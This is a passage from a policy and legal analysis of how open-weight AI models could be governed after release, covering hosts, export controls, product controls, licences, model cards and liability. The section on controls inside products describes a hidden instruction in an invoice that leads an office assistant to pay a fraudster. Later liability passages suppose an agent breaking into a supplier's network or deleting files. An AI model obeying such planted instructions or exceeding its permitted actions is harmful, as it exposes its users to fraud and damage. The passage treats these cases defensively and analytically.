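A download site can see the file, its description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads, but not what people do with the model afterwards. An inference service, which runs the model for paying customers, can also see their requests and the model's answers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the result of a 2024 workshop held with the software platform GitHub, notes that such a service can monitor how people use the model, much as an application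 developer can.

Partnership on AI uses the example of fake intimate images to show how different parties could divide the work of preventing abuse. Publishers can screen their training data, and modifiers can add filters. Hosts can remove models adapted to make such images, application developers can detect the images and let users report them, and social media platforms can limit their spread. Not every incident involves all these parties, so no single measure will prevent all the abuse.

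#### Download sites

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's site is the provider, and the site is not. This is sensible, because otherwise Hugging Face would have to document the training of hundreds of thousands of models it knows little about. But Hugging Face still decides whether to accept a file, how to present it and whether to keep it available.

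A download site can easily check whether a model has a licence and a description, whether the uploader has named the base model, and whether a digital signature shows that the file came from its stated publisher. This last check would meet much of the duty that Buytaert proposes for distributors. The site can also compare new files with those it has removed, but an exact comparison fails if even one weight has been changed.

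Testing how a model behaves is expensive. A hosting site would need at least two terabytes of graphics memory to test the full version of Inkling, and it would have to repeat the test for each modified version. A duty to test every upload before anyone could download it would probably close most sites to small publishers. The law could instead require large sites to act quickly on credible reports and to test the most popular modified versions of systemic-risk models.

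Sites also need to know what they have to remove. The clearest cases are models that are illegal in themselves. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. A model that only refuses fewer requests than the original is harder to classify, because security researchers and novelists may have good reasons to use it. The legal duty to remove a model should therefore depend on what it can do, not on whether its page calls it "uncensored".

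Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't affect existing copies, but it can keep a dangerous version from most casual users, because many users search only one or two large sites.

#### Inference services

A service that runs an open-weight model controls its customers' use about as well as a closed developer does. Its filters run on its own servers, so they work even if someone has removed the model's refusals. If the law requires closed developers to monitor for attempts to build weapons, it should require the same of companies that sell access to an equally capable open model.

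Many companies can host the same open model, so a criminal can look for the one with the weakest checks. This is a reason for a legal minimum on checks, since a careful host may otherwise lose customers to a careless one. Some customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A hospital, for example, may not want a host to store the patient records it sends. The host could scan such requests automatically without keeping them, or let the hospital hold the records itself.

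Hosts matter most for models that few people can run themselves. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model scored 84.5 in Z.AI's own test on CyberGym, a benchmark for this skill, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. It was worse than Fable 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Running GLM-5.3 locally takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many users will need a host.

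The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 links to hosted services and gives instructions for running the model on one's own machine. Rules for hosts would cover people who use the hosted services but not those who run the model themselves.

### Export controls at points of access

Export controls, which require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad, could also limit who uses a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had used export controls on an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

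Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware, in any country.

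The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that export controls traditionally assume an item moves from one country to another. When a foreign customer uses a hosted model, the weights stay on American servers and only requests and answers cross the border. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything by answering such a request.

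Copies of published weights cross the border, and nobody can stop them. A January 2025 rule on exporting model weights therefore left out open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* reported. Tech Policy Press notes that the government isn't enforcing the requirement even for closed models.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is the period before publication, when a government could require a licence to send the weights to a foreign partner. Another is the supply of advanced chips, which foreign hosts need to run the largest models. Limiting chips would also affect hospitals and universities that use them for other purposes.

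Controls on American inference services look less promising for open models. If an American host had to refuse a foreign customer who wanted to use GLM-5.3, the customer could go to a host in another country or rent suitable hardware. The control might delay someone who didn't know how to do either. It would also require hosts to check nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do for its own customers at short notice. Checks on identity and suspicious behaviour would be more useful than nationality checks for stopping criminals, since many of them live in the country they attack.

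### Controls inside products

A product builder decides what a model can access and do. This matters even for a model nobody has modified, because an ordinary mistake can do serious damage when the model can use a bank account or a company's servers.

An AI office assistant might read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. A fraudster could send an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account, which the model may ignore or follow. The builder can use three kinds of control to limit the damage.

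- **Permissions** limit what the model can do. The builder could let the assistant pay only accounts already on the supplier list, up to €500 each. The payment software enforces the limit, so it works even when the model has been fooled.
- **Human approval** covers exceptions. An employee would have to approve any larger payment or new account after seeing the invoice and the account details, and not just the model's summary.
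- **Logging** records which document the model read, what it tried to do, who approved it and which version of the weights was running. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit these records.

These controls run outside the weights, so they still work if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. A builder can also test them without knowing how the publisher trained the model. For a company that uses open weights honestly, they probably protect better against expensive accidents than any safeguard the publisher could add.

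Human approval is the easiest of these to do badly. An employee who has to approve 300 payments a day will soon stop reading them. A builder should therefore use permissions for routine cases and ask for approval only when the decision is unusual or hard to reverse. Logging helps the builder find the cause of a mistake, correct it and warn others who use the same model, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake.

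The AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, and many ordinary agents, probably including the invoice assistant, aren't high-risk under the Act. A simple rule for agents could fill part of this gap. Anyone who gives an agent the power to spend money, delete data or change other people's systems would have to limit that power, keep records and be able to stop the agent. The rule would apply equally to open and closed models, because the builder makes these decisions in both cases.

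A builder can also become responsible for the model itself. If a publisher clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and a builder then sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider. The publisher's European duties would then pass to the builder, which would have to answer for training it did not observe. The builder can avoid these duties by choosing another model.

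Controls like these don't stop a builder who wants to cause harm. Someone who makes a tool for stealing passwords will give the model every permission it needs and keep no logs that police could use.

### Licences, use policies and model cards

Publishers have their own tools for influencing what happens after release. A licence sets the legal terms for using and sharing the weights. A use policy lists forbidden uses, such as fraud or making weapons. A model card describes the model and, ideally, its limits and how the publisher tested it.

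*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the model's page included | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
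| A use policy | 21.2% |

The last figure excludes Alibaba's use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. The researchers left the policy out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would nearly double the share to about 40%, but their choice is reasonable because a person who downloads a Qwen model could easily never learn that the policy exists.

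The figure for safety information probably overstates the quality of the cards, because Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related words, which can't establish whether the information is useful. They found that safety sections often contain only general warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content, and don't describe what the publisher tested or when its safeguards failed. More popular models didn't have more thorough cards, and a card's coverage depended mainly on who had published the model, so demand from users doesn't seem to be improving the cards.

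#### Why use policies bind so weakly

A use policy normally binds only users who agree to it. Someone can download a model without agreeing to anything, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. Chae and colleagues also doubt that copyright protects model weights, because it requires a human author. If they are right, a publisher may have no copyright to enforce against someone who ignores the licence.

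Apache 2.0 and MIT, the most common permissive licences in the sample, let people use the material for any purpose. A publisher that adds a list of forbidden uses is therefore trying to withdraw permission that the licence gives. Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail, and the person who reposted Inkling without its use policy relied on much the same argument.

A publisher can avoid the contradiction by writing the restrictions into the licence. About 18% of the models in the sample had a custom licence of this kind, including Meta's Llama models. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 adapted to models, with a use policy and clear terms on using a model's outputs to train other models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but gave GLM-5.3 its own licence. The EU's exemption for open-source models allows proportionate safety terms, so a publisher can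 forbid a few dangerous uses and keep the exemption.

Even a well-written licence is hard to enforce, because the publisher usually can't see violations and has little reason to sue a stranger in another country over a model it gave away. The terms mainly influence companies with lawyers, reputations and customers, which were unlikely to use the model for fraud anyway. They can still help a publisher in a dispute with such a company, or when asking a host to remove a modified version. A law shouldn't treat them as a substitute for testing the model before release.

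#### Better model cards

Model cards may be more useful than use policies because they help people who already want to be careful. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card covering which other models and synthetic data influenced the model, how the publisher trained its safety behaviour, and what happened when testers tried realistic misuse. Someone adapting Inkling, for instance, might want to know that it was trained partly on examples generated by Kimi K2.5, since it could have picked up some of that model's behaviour.

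Chae and colleagues would leave this to voluntary action by publishers and sites. They suggest that sites could give well-documented models more prominence, ask users to acknowledge safety information before downloading, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They concede that publishers may report only what makes them look good, and suggest outside audits as one remedy.

Nearly every popular model already has a model card, but publishers still decide what to put in it. For the most capable models, a law could therefore require a short standard card, make the publisher responsible for its accuracy, and require large download sites to check that it is there. Modifiers who repost a model would keep the original card and add their changes. This would take a modifier perhaps an hour and give product builders information that they can't recover from the weights.

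### Private copies that run locally

No host or product builder is involved when someone downloads a model and runs it at home. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. The farmers benefit from not needing anyone else's service or permission, and so does a person who uses a local model to write threats or fake documents.

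How many people can run a model in private depends largely on its size. Each weight normally takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, so running it takes specialised hardware or a very expensive computer. For now, the models that are easiest to run in private are among the least capable. This will change as small models improve and memory gets cheaper.

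Some people will rent the hardware to run a large model instead of buying it. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine normally doesn't see what its customer asks the model, but it knows who pays and how many chips they use. Requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent enough hardware to run the most capable models would give investigators a lead after an attack. The requirement wouldn't cover groups that own their machines or rent from a cloud company in a country without such a rule.

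The law can also prohibit some uses of a private copy, or even possession of certain models. An offence covering models built to make sexual images of children could apply to a file on a home computer as well as one on a public site. But the police would usually find the file on a home computer only after something else had led them to its owner, such as a victim's report or a payment that a bank had flagged.

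## Liability for harm caused with a released model

The duties discussed so far apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, while liability law applies when an injured person asks a court to make somebody else pay.

Suppose a publisher releases a language model free of charge under the Apache 2.0 licence. A modifier fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests and posts the result online. A product builder sells anonymous access to this version as a writing and customer-service tool. A user signs up under a false name and uses the tool to run a fake online pharmacy, selling heart pills that contain no medicine. A customer spends $2,000 on the pills and keeps taking them because the model answers her questions convincingly. She has a heart attack, and her hospital bills come to $98,000. The user is plainly liable for fraud but has disappeared, so her lawyer considers claims against the publisher, the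 modifier and the product builder.

### Negligence in the United States

In an American negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a kind of harm that the law compensates.

American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, though the exceptions vary by state. If the pills had not harmed her and she had lost only her $2,000, her claim against the publisher would probably have failed at once. Most fraud victims lose only money, so even a careless publisher faces little risk of liability for ordinary fraud.

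People normally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but courts hesitate to impose that duty when a criminal the defendant doesn't know causes the injury. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed people shot with illegally obtained guns no duty of care in how they marketed their products. Too many other people stood between the manufacturer and the gunman, whom the manufacturer couldn't control. A publisher of weights would make the same argument. The product builder is in a weaker position because it deals directly with the user, can see the requests and can close the account.

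Courts often judge whether a defendant took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $200,000 test would have lowered the chance of a $50 million loss by one percentage point. Its expected benefit was $500,000, so skipping it was careless. A defendant cannot excuse this by showing that other companies skip the test too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about, although the industry had not generally adopted radios. Casper and colleagues found that only one of ten popular open-weight model families came with a report on hostile modification, so this precedent could matter to the developers of the other nine. Courts can also treat voluntary testing standards as evidence of what a reasonable publisher would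 have done.

The customer must then show that she wouldn't have been hurt if the publisher had been careful. The publisher will reply that the user could have chosen another open model or written the website by hand. This is the marginal-risk question again, but the customer has to answer it for one crime, usually without any records.

A careless party can remain liable even when somebody else's crime causes the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant whom an intruder had attacked in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline, though that security was meant to keep criminals out. The same reasoning limits the liability of a model's publisher. If the publisher carelessly skipped testing whether the model helps users with pathogens, it would not become liable for a fake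 pharmacy that somebody used the model to set up, because those tests would not have prevented that use.

The product builder is therefore the most promising defendant. It knew that the model it sold did not refuse requests, and it accepted false names from customers and ran no filter. The modifier also knew what the change would do, but it posted the model publicly and can argue, like the publisher, that the crime was too remote from its own actions. If nobody can identify the modifier, a case against it will not get as far as that argument.

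### Product liability in the United States

Product liability depends more on what was wrong with the product than on how the defendant behaved. If a product leaves the factory with a flaw that isn't part of its design, the seller can be liable even if it took every care. When the complaint is about the design itself, courts in many states consider whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is much like the test for negligence.

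Courts have only begun to decide whether AI models and the apps built on them are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on either point.

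That case concerned a hosted app, and product liability may be harder still to apply to weights released for free. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, applies product liability to commercial distribution, which includes giving a product away to promote some other business. A university that uploads a model is probably not covered, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service may be.

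Even then, the customer would struggle to identify a safer design. She could propose a model whose refusals survive fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of every model they tested. The publisher also could not have removed from the training data everything that helps someone write a pharmacy's website. A victim of a biological attack might find it easier to identify a safer design, because filtering out virology papers is feasible and has some evidence to support it.

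A publisher can also argue that it supplied only a component. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A steelmaker doesn't become liable because somebody makes a bad ladder from its steel. A publisher that only uploads a general-purpose model has a similar defence, but the defence is much weaker if the publisher helps a customer tune the model for a medical product.

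#### Removing the guard

Two New York cases about factory and shop machinery closely resemble the removal of a model's refusals. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a substantial alteration that made a safe machine dangerous. It also held that manufacturers did not have to design safety features that nobody could get around.

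In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of his arm in a meat grinder after somebody had removed its guard. The court held that the manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using the grinder without its guard.

Together these cases suggest that a publisher isn't liable merely because someone strips its model's refusals, but may have to warn people about what happens without them. Such a warning helps a company that might weaken the refusals by accident while fine-tuning on its own documents, but not the customer of the fake pharmacy, who will never read the model card. Other states are more willing to hold manufacturers liable for alterations they could foresee, and publishers can foresee that people will strip a model's refusals.

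### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A model uploaded in July 2026, such as Inkling, will probably stay under the old rules unless its publisher substantially changes it.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and the recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

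The recitals exclude mere information, including bare source code. A court may therefore have to decide whether a file of weights, which does nothing until other software runs it, counts as software or as information. The product builder can't take advantage of this doubt, because it sells a working service.

#### Open-source software and the companies that use it

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository isn't by itself a commercial activity, but charging for the software is. Supplying it in return for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that publishes a model for research should therefore be exempt.

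Thinking Machines Lab is a harder case, because a court could see the free release of Inkling as part of its paid fine-tuning business. It might also decide that an open-weight model without its training code isn't open-source software, since the recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared.

If a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that software and the original developer is not. The builder in the example therefore couldn't shift liability to a university that had published the model. This rule fits the control principle well, because the builder chose the model, could have tested it and earns money from it. It also gives builders a reason to prefer models whose publishers document their tests.

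#### The manufacturer's control

The directive's definition of "manufacturer's control" covers more than the practical ability to decide what happens to a particular copy. A manufacturer has control when it adds a component or modifies the product, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply software updates.

Consent is an awkward test for open weights because Apache 2.0 permits everyone to modify the model. If that general permission counted as consent, every stranger's version would remain within the publisher's control, including one with its refusals removed. The recitals support a narrower reading, at least for components, since a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by not prohibiting it. An open licence goes a little further, but courts would do better to require consent to the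 particular change, which a publisher that has never heard of the modifier hasn't given.

The test based on updates could also keep a commercial publisher in control for years, since the publisher can nearly always upload a corrected version. It could then be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. However, the recitals exclude liability when a product's owner doesn't install an update the manufacturer supplied. The publisher therefore has to offer the correction but doesn't have to make users install it.

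Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market takes over as its manufacturer. Removing a model's refusals could well count as a substantial modification. But if the modifier posted the result as a free hobby project, the exclusion for non-commercial software would probably apply, and the builder would again be the only party left to sue.

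#### What the customer could recover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. The customer can claim for her heart attack, but someone who only lost money to a fraudster must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European law.

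The customer also has to prove that the service was defective and that the defect injured her. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose its evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a forum post, concludes that the burden of proving causation prevents most claimants from getting a remedy, which seems too pessimistic for a hosted service. But the disclosure and presumption rules help very little if the user ran the model on a private machine, because no company has records to disclose.

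A builder can't reduce its liability to the customer by pointing out that a criminal also contributed to her injury. It has a better chance arguing that the service wasn't defective because the model did exactly what its user asked, just as a kitchen knife isn't considered defective merely because someone used it in a stabbing. Selling anonymous access to a model without refusals is harder to defend than selling knives, but the customer might still lose on this point.

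| Party | US negligence | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Weak claim unless it ignored a specific danger | Weak claim, because somebody else altered the model | No claim if the release was non-commercial; otherwise weak, because of the alteration |
| Modifier | Possible claim, if anyone can find the modifier | Weak claim if the upload was non-commercial | Probably no claim if the upload was non-commercial |
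| Product builder | Strongest claim | Possible claim, if the service is a defective product | Possible claim, if the service is defective |

### The SAFE AI Act and other American bills

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call its liability regime ambitious because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

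As described, the draft would do little to help the fake pharmacy's customer, because the model did what its user intended. It is better suited to accidents involving agents. If a company asked an agent to tidy a database and the agent broke into a supplier's network instead, the supplier could claim against the agent's developer.

Hashim and colleagues' description doesn't settle the crucial question for open weights, which is whether a model still counts as the publisher's after a stranger has fine-tuned it. If the publisher remained liable for every later version, it could be held responsible for an agent that someone else had trained to be reckless. But if any modification ended its liability, the publisher could escape responsibility for its own flaws because a customer had fine-tuned the model on invoices. A sensible rule would treat whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the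 new version but keep the publisher liable for flaws already in the original.

The civil penalties that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in November would normally go to the government, not to victims. States could still give victims stronger claims of their own.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have left state product liability law in place, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the draft authorised penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and gave a liability shield to the private organisations that audit developers. A victim might therefore be able to sue a publisher but not the auditor that carelessly approved its work. Auditors may need some protection to be willing to take the job, but too much would remove a reason to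 be thorough.

Other proposals rely on a general duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Nearly any misuse of a general-purpose model is broadly foreseeable, so the effect on publishers would depend on how much care courts expected of them. In September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty that only a regulator can enforce doesn't compensate victims. A House Democrat's draft, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, aims instead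 to make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting, that remain very dangerous even when done carefully.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants states to extend strict liability to frontier models that cause catastrophic harm. Under its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), victims would not have to prove a defect. All the frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. That developer could then recover from the others in proportion to each one's contribution to the harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing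 that its model had acted unexpectedly or on its own.

A good argument for this is that victims rarely have the evidence they need. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), a companion proposal, finds that developers have nearly exclusive access to a model's design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. It concludes that they are best placed to prevent harm. An open-weight publisher does have nearly exclusive access to the first three, but it gives up most of the control mechanisms when it uploads the weights.

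Another objection in the companion bill is that developers use contracts with other businesses to disclaim liability and shift it downstream. Apache 2.0 also includes a disclaimer, but it can only affect people who accept the licence. The fake pharmacy's customer never accepted it, so the disclaimer wouldn't stop her from suing.

Strict liability also makes a publisher consider the danger that remains after it has taken every reasonable precaution. Under negligence it can ignore that danger because it won't have to pay for the harm. This is an advantage when one more release could cause a catastrophe. But a publisher that gives its weights away receives only a small part of their benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is worth $50 million to the public and $2 million to its publisher, and that careful precautions still leave $10 million of expected harm. The release is worthwhile,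 but a publisher liable for all the harm would lose $8 million. A closed developer could raise its prices to cover the cost.

Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the model bill does, reduces this problem and leaves cases like the fake pharmacy to ordinary law. The bill poses another difficulty for open weights because its definition of a high-capability model includes abilities that come from "subsequent fine-tuning". This stops a developer from releasing a weak model and strengthening it later, as the Future of Life Institute presumably intends. But the law should make clear that a publisher isn't liable for dangerous abilities that a stranger added with new data and a lot of computing. The publisher should be liable for abilities that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can restore, because it could have tested for them.

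A catastrophe could cost far more than any one publisher can pay, even under strict liability. Nuclear power raised the same problem, and American law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and share larger losses through an industry pool. A strict liability law for AI would need something similar, though insurers know much less about how often open-weight models will cause disasters than they do about reactors.

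### Protection for publishers that take care

Another approach is to protect a publisher from lawsuits over other people's misuse if it met certain duties before release. A publisher would know in advance what it had to do, and a court could dismiss a weak claim early. Without early dismissal, legal fees could bankrupt a small publisher even if it would eventually win.

Existing proposals would protect developers from liability in exchange for too little. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also comply by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A developer that was careless but not reckless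 could therefore escape liability for a catastrophe. Publishing a protocol also doesn't prove that the developer followed it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would similarly shield developers from liability if they disclosed how they had trained their models and what specifications they had set, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The bill mainly covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who are expected to check its output. It would therefore do little to help the publisher in the pharmacy example. It makes more sense when a doctor uses a closed model badly.

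*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on one frontier developer's policy proposals, argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour (a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions), would give a developer's other obligations consequences. The institute is right about blanket protection, and Choi's comparison with charitable immunity is also a good reason not to protect a publisher just because its model is free. But a narrower safe harbour could strengthen the duties before release, because a publisher that neglected them would lose its protection.

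The publisher of a highly capable model should get this protection only if it runs worst-case tests, keeps the model below the danger threshold, reports the results honestly and warns hosts about serious flaws it discovers later. The protection should cover only harm that depended on someone else's misuse or substantial modification. It shouldn't cover harm caused by a flaw in the original model, such as a tendency to delete files when an honest company uses it as an agent. A publisher that hid a bad test result would lose the protection, and victims would need access to the test records to discover this.

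The main danger of granting publishers immunity for running a required list of tests is that the list will go out of date and publishers will do nothing beyond it. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not as conclusive proof. A legislature could likewise presume that a compliant publisher was careful, but let a victim prove that the publisher knew of a danger the required tests had missed. Publishers would have less certainty than under full immunity, but they know their own models best and should have a reason to use that knowledge.

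### When the wrongdoer cannot be found or cannot pay

Suppose a customer loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the user, 15% to the modifier, 25% to the product builder and none to the publisher, which was careful. Nobody can find the user or the modifier. American states differ on whether the builder must then pay only its $25,000 share or the full $100,000.

| Rule | Customer receives if the builder can pay | Customer receives if the builder is bankrupt |
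|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with each party paying only its own share | $25,000 | Nothing |
| Negligence, with joint and several liability | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Strict, joint liability that includes the publisher | $100,000 | $100,000 from the publisher |

Conditional protection for the publisher wouldn't change either of the first two rows, because a careful publisher isn't liable for negligence anyway. It would only save the publisher the expense of proving at length that it was careful.

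If the builder can pay, joint liability helps the customer as much as strict liability for the publisher would. Legislators could therefore require companies that sell access to capable models to carry insurance. Insurers would probably charge a service more if it accepted false names and ran no filters, which would give it a reason to improve before anyone got hurt. Joint liability can be harsh on a builder that was only slightly at fault, so legislators might reserve it for builders that ignored basic precautions.

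Insurance for builders does not help when a user downloads the stripped model and runs it at home. The user then has nobody to sue except the publisher, and only strict liability would make a careful publisher pay. There is a reasonable case for strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, when the harm is catastrophic. For ordinary crimes, it would turn publishers into insurers against fraud by strangers, and a compensation fund would be a better way to help victims. The EU directive allows member states to use such schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable under its rules or the liable companies are insolvent. If contributions depended on what companies earn from AI services, a university that published a model and sold nothing would pay nothing, and the fund could still pay the user's hospital bills.

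## Effects on open-source AI

A law that sets the same rules for open and closed models can still make open ones much harder to publish. The way a legislature divides duties between publishers and everyone else will therefore affect which models people can download and who publishes them.

### Who gains and who loses

A legislature could impose duties only before release, also hold the publisher responsible for later use, or give each party duties for what it controls.

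| | Duties only before release | Publisher also answers for later use | Each party has duties for what it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight publisher | Pays for tests, then knows its costs | Faces costs it cannot limit | Pays for tests and for monitoring its own service |
| University or small publisher | May struggle with fixed costs | Probably stops publishing capable models | May struggle with fixed costs |
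| Closed developer | Pays for the same tests as open rivals | Gains if open rivals withdraw | Pays for tests and for monitoring |
| Host or product builder | Pays little | Pays little, but has fewer models to choose from | Pays for monitoring, permissions and logs |
| Victims of misuse | Get little help against careless hosts and builders | Can sue the publisher, if any remain | Get help against careless hosts and builders, but little against private users |

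Product builders would like somebody else to be liable, but they would lose a cheap supply of models if publishers stopped releasing them. They also already do much of the work in the last column. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to companies, warns that a business running an open-weight model itself has to handle access controls, monitoring and security flaws. The publisher may also offer no indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's legal losses).

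### Liability and watermarking

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, argue that rules can burden open developers more than closed ones even when they don't mention openness. One of their main examples is liability for what people do with a model. A closed developer can limit its exposure by monitoring its customers, and some are confident enough to offer customers copyright indemnities. An open-weight publisher would have the same liability but no way to limit it.

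They make a similar argument about watermarks. A text watermark is a hidden signal, usually a slight bias in the choice of words. The program that runs the model normally adds it, so people who run their own copy can leave it out. The 2023 version of *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, adds that fine-tuning removed the watermarks of the time.

The brief also points out that some proposed rules would not have addressed the best-documented harm from open models, which was fake sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. A licensing system for models that take a lot of computing to train would not have covered the image models responsible, because they need much less of it than large language models.

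Bommasani and colleagues were making predictions and had no count of releases that liability had prevented. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post about the brief, predicted that liability and watermarking duties would lead to "a de facto ban". That prediction is probably right for a rule that makes publishers pay for all misuse or guarantee every watermark, but it is too strong for a negligence rule, under which a careful publisher would owe nothing.

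Since then, legislators have mostly avoided the kind of liability that worried Bommasani and colleagues. California left liability for catastrophic harm out of SB 53. The EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive and excluded non-commercial open-source software from its new product liability rules.

Watermarking duties have become law in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. An open-source licence doesn't exempt them. But the duty applies to complete systems, and the marking has to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. A developer that publishes only the weights could cite both limits in its defence.

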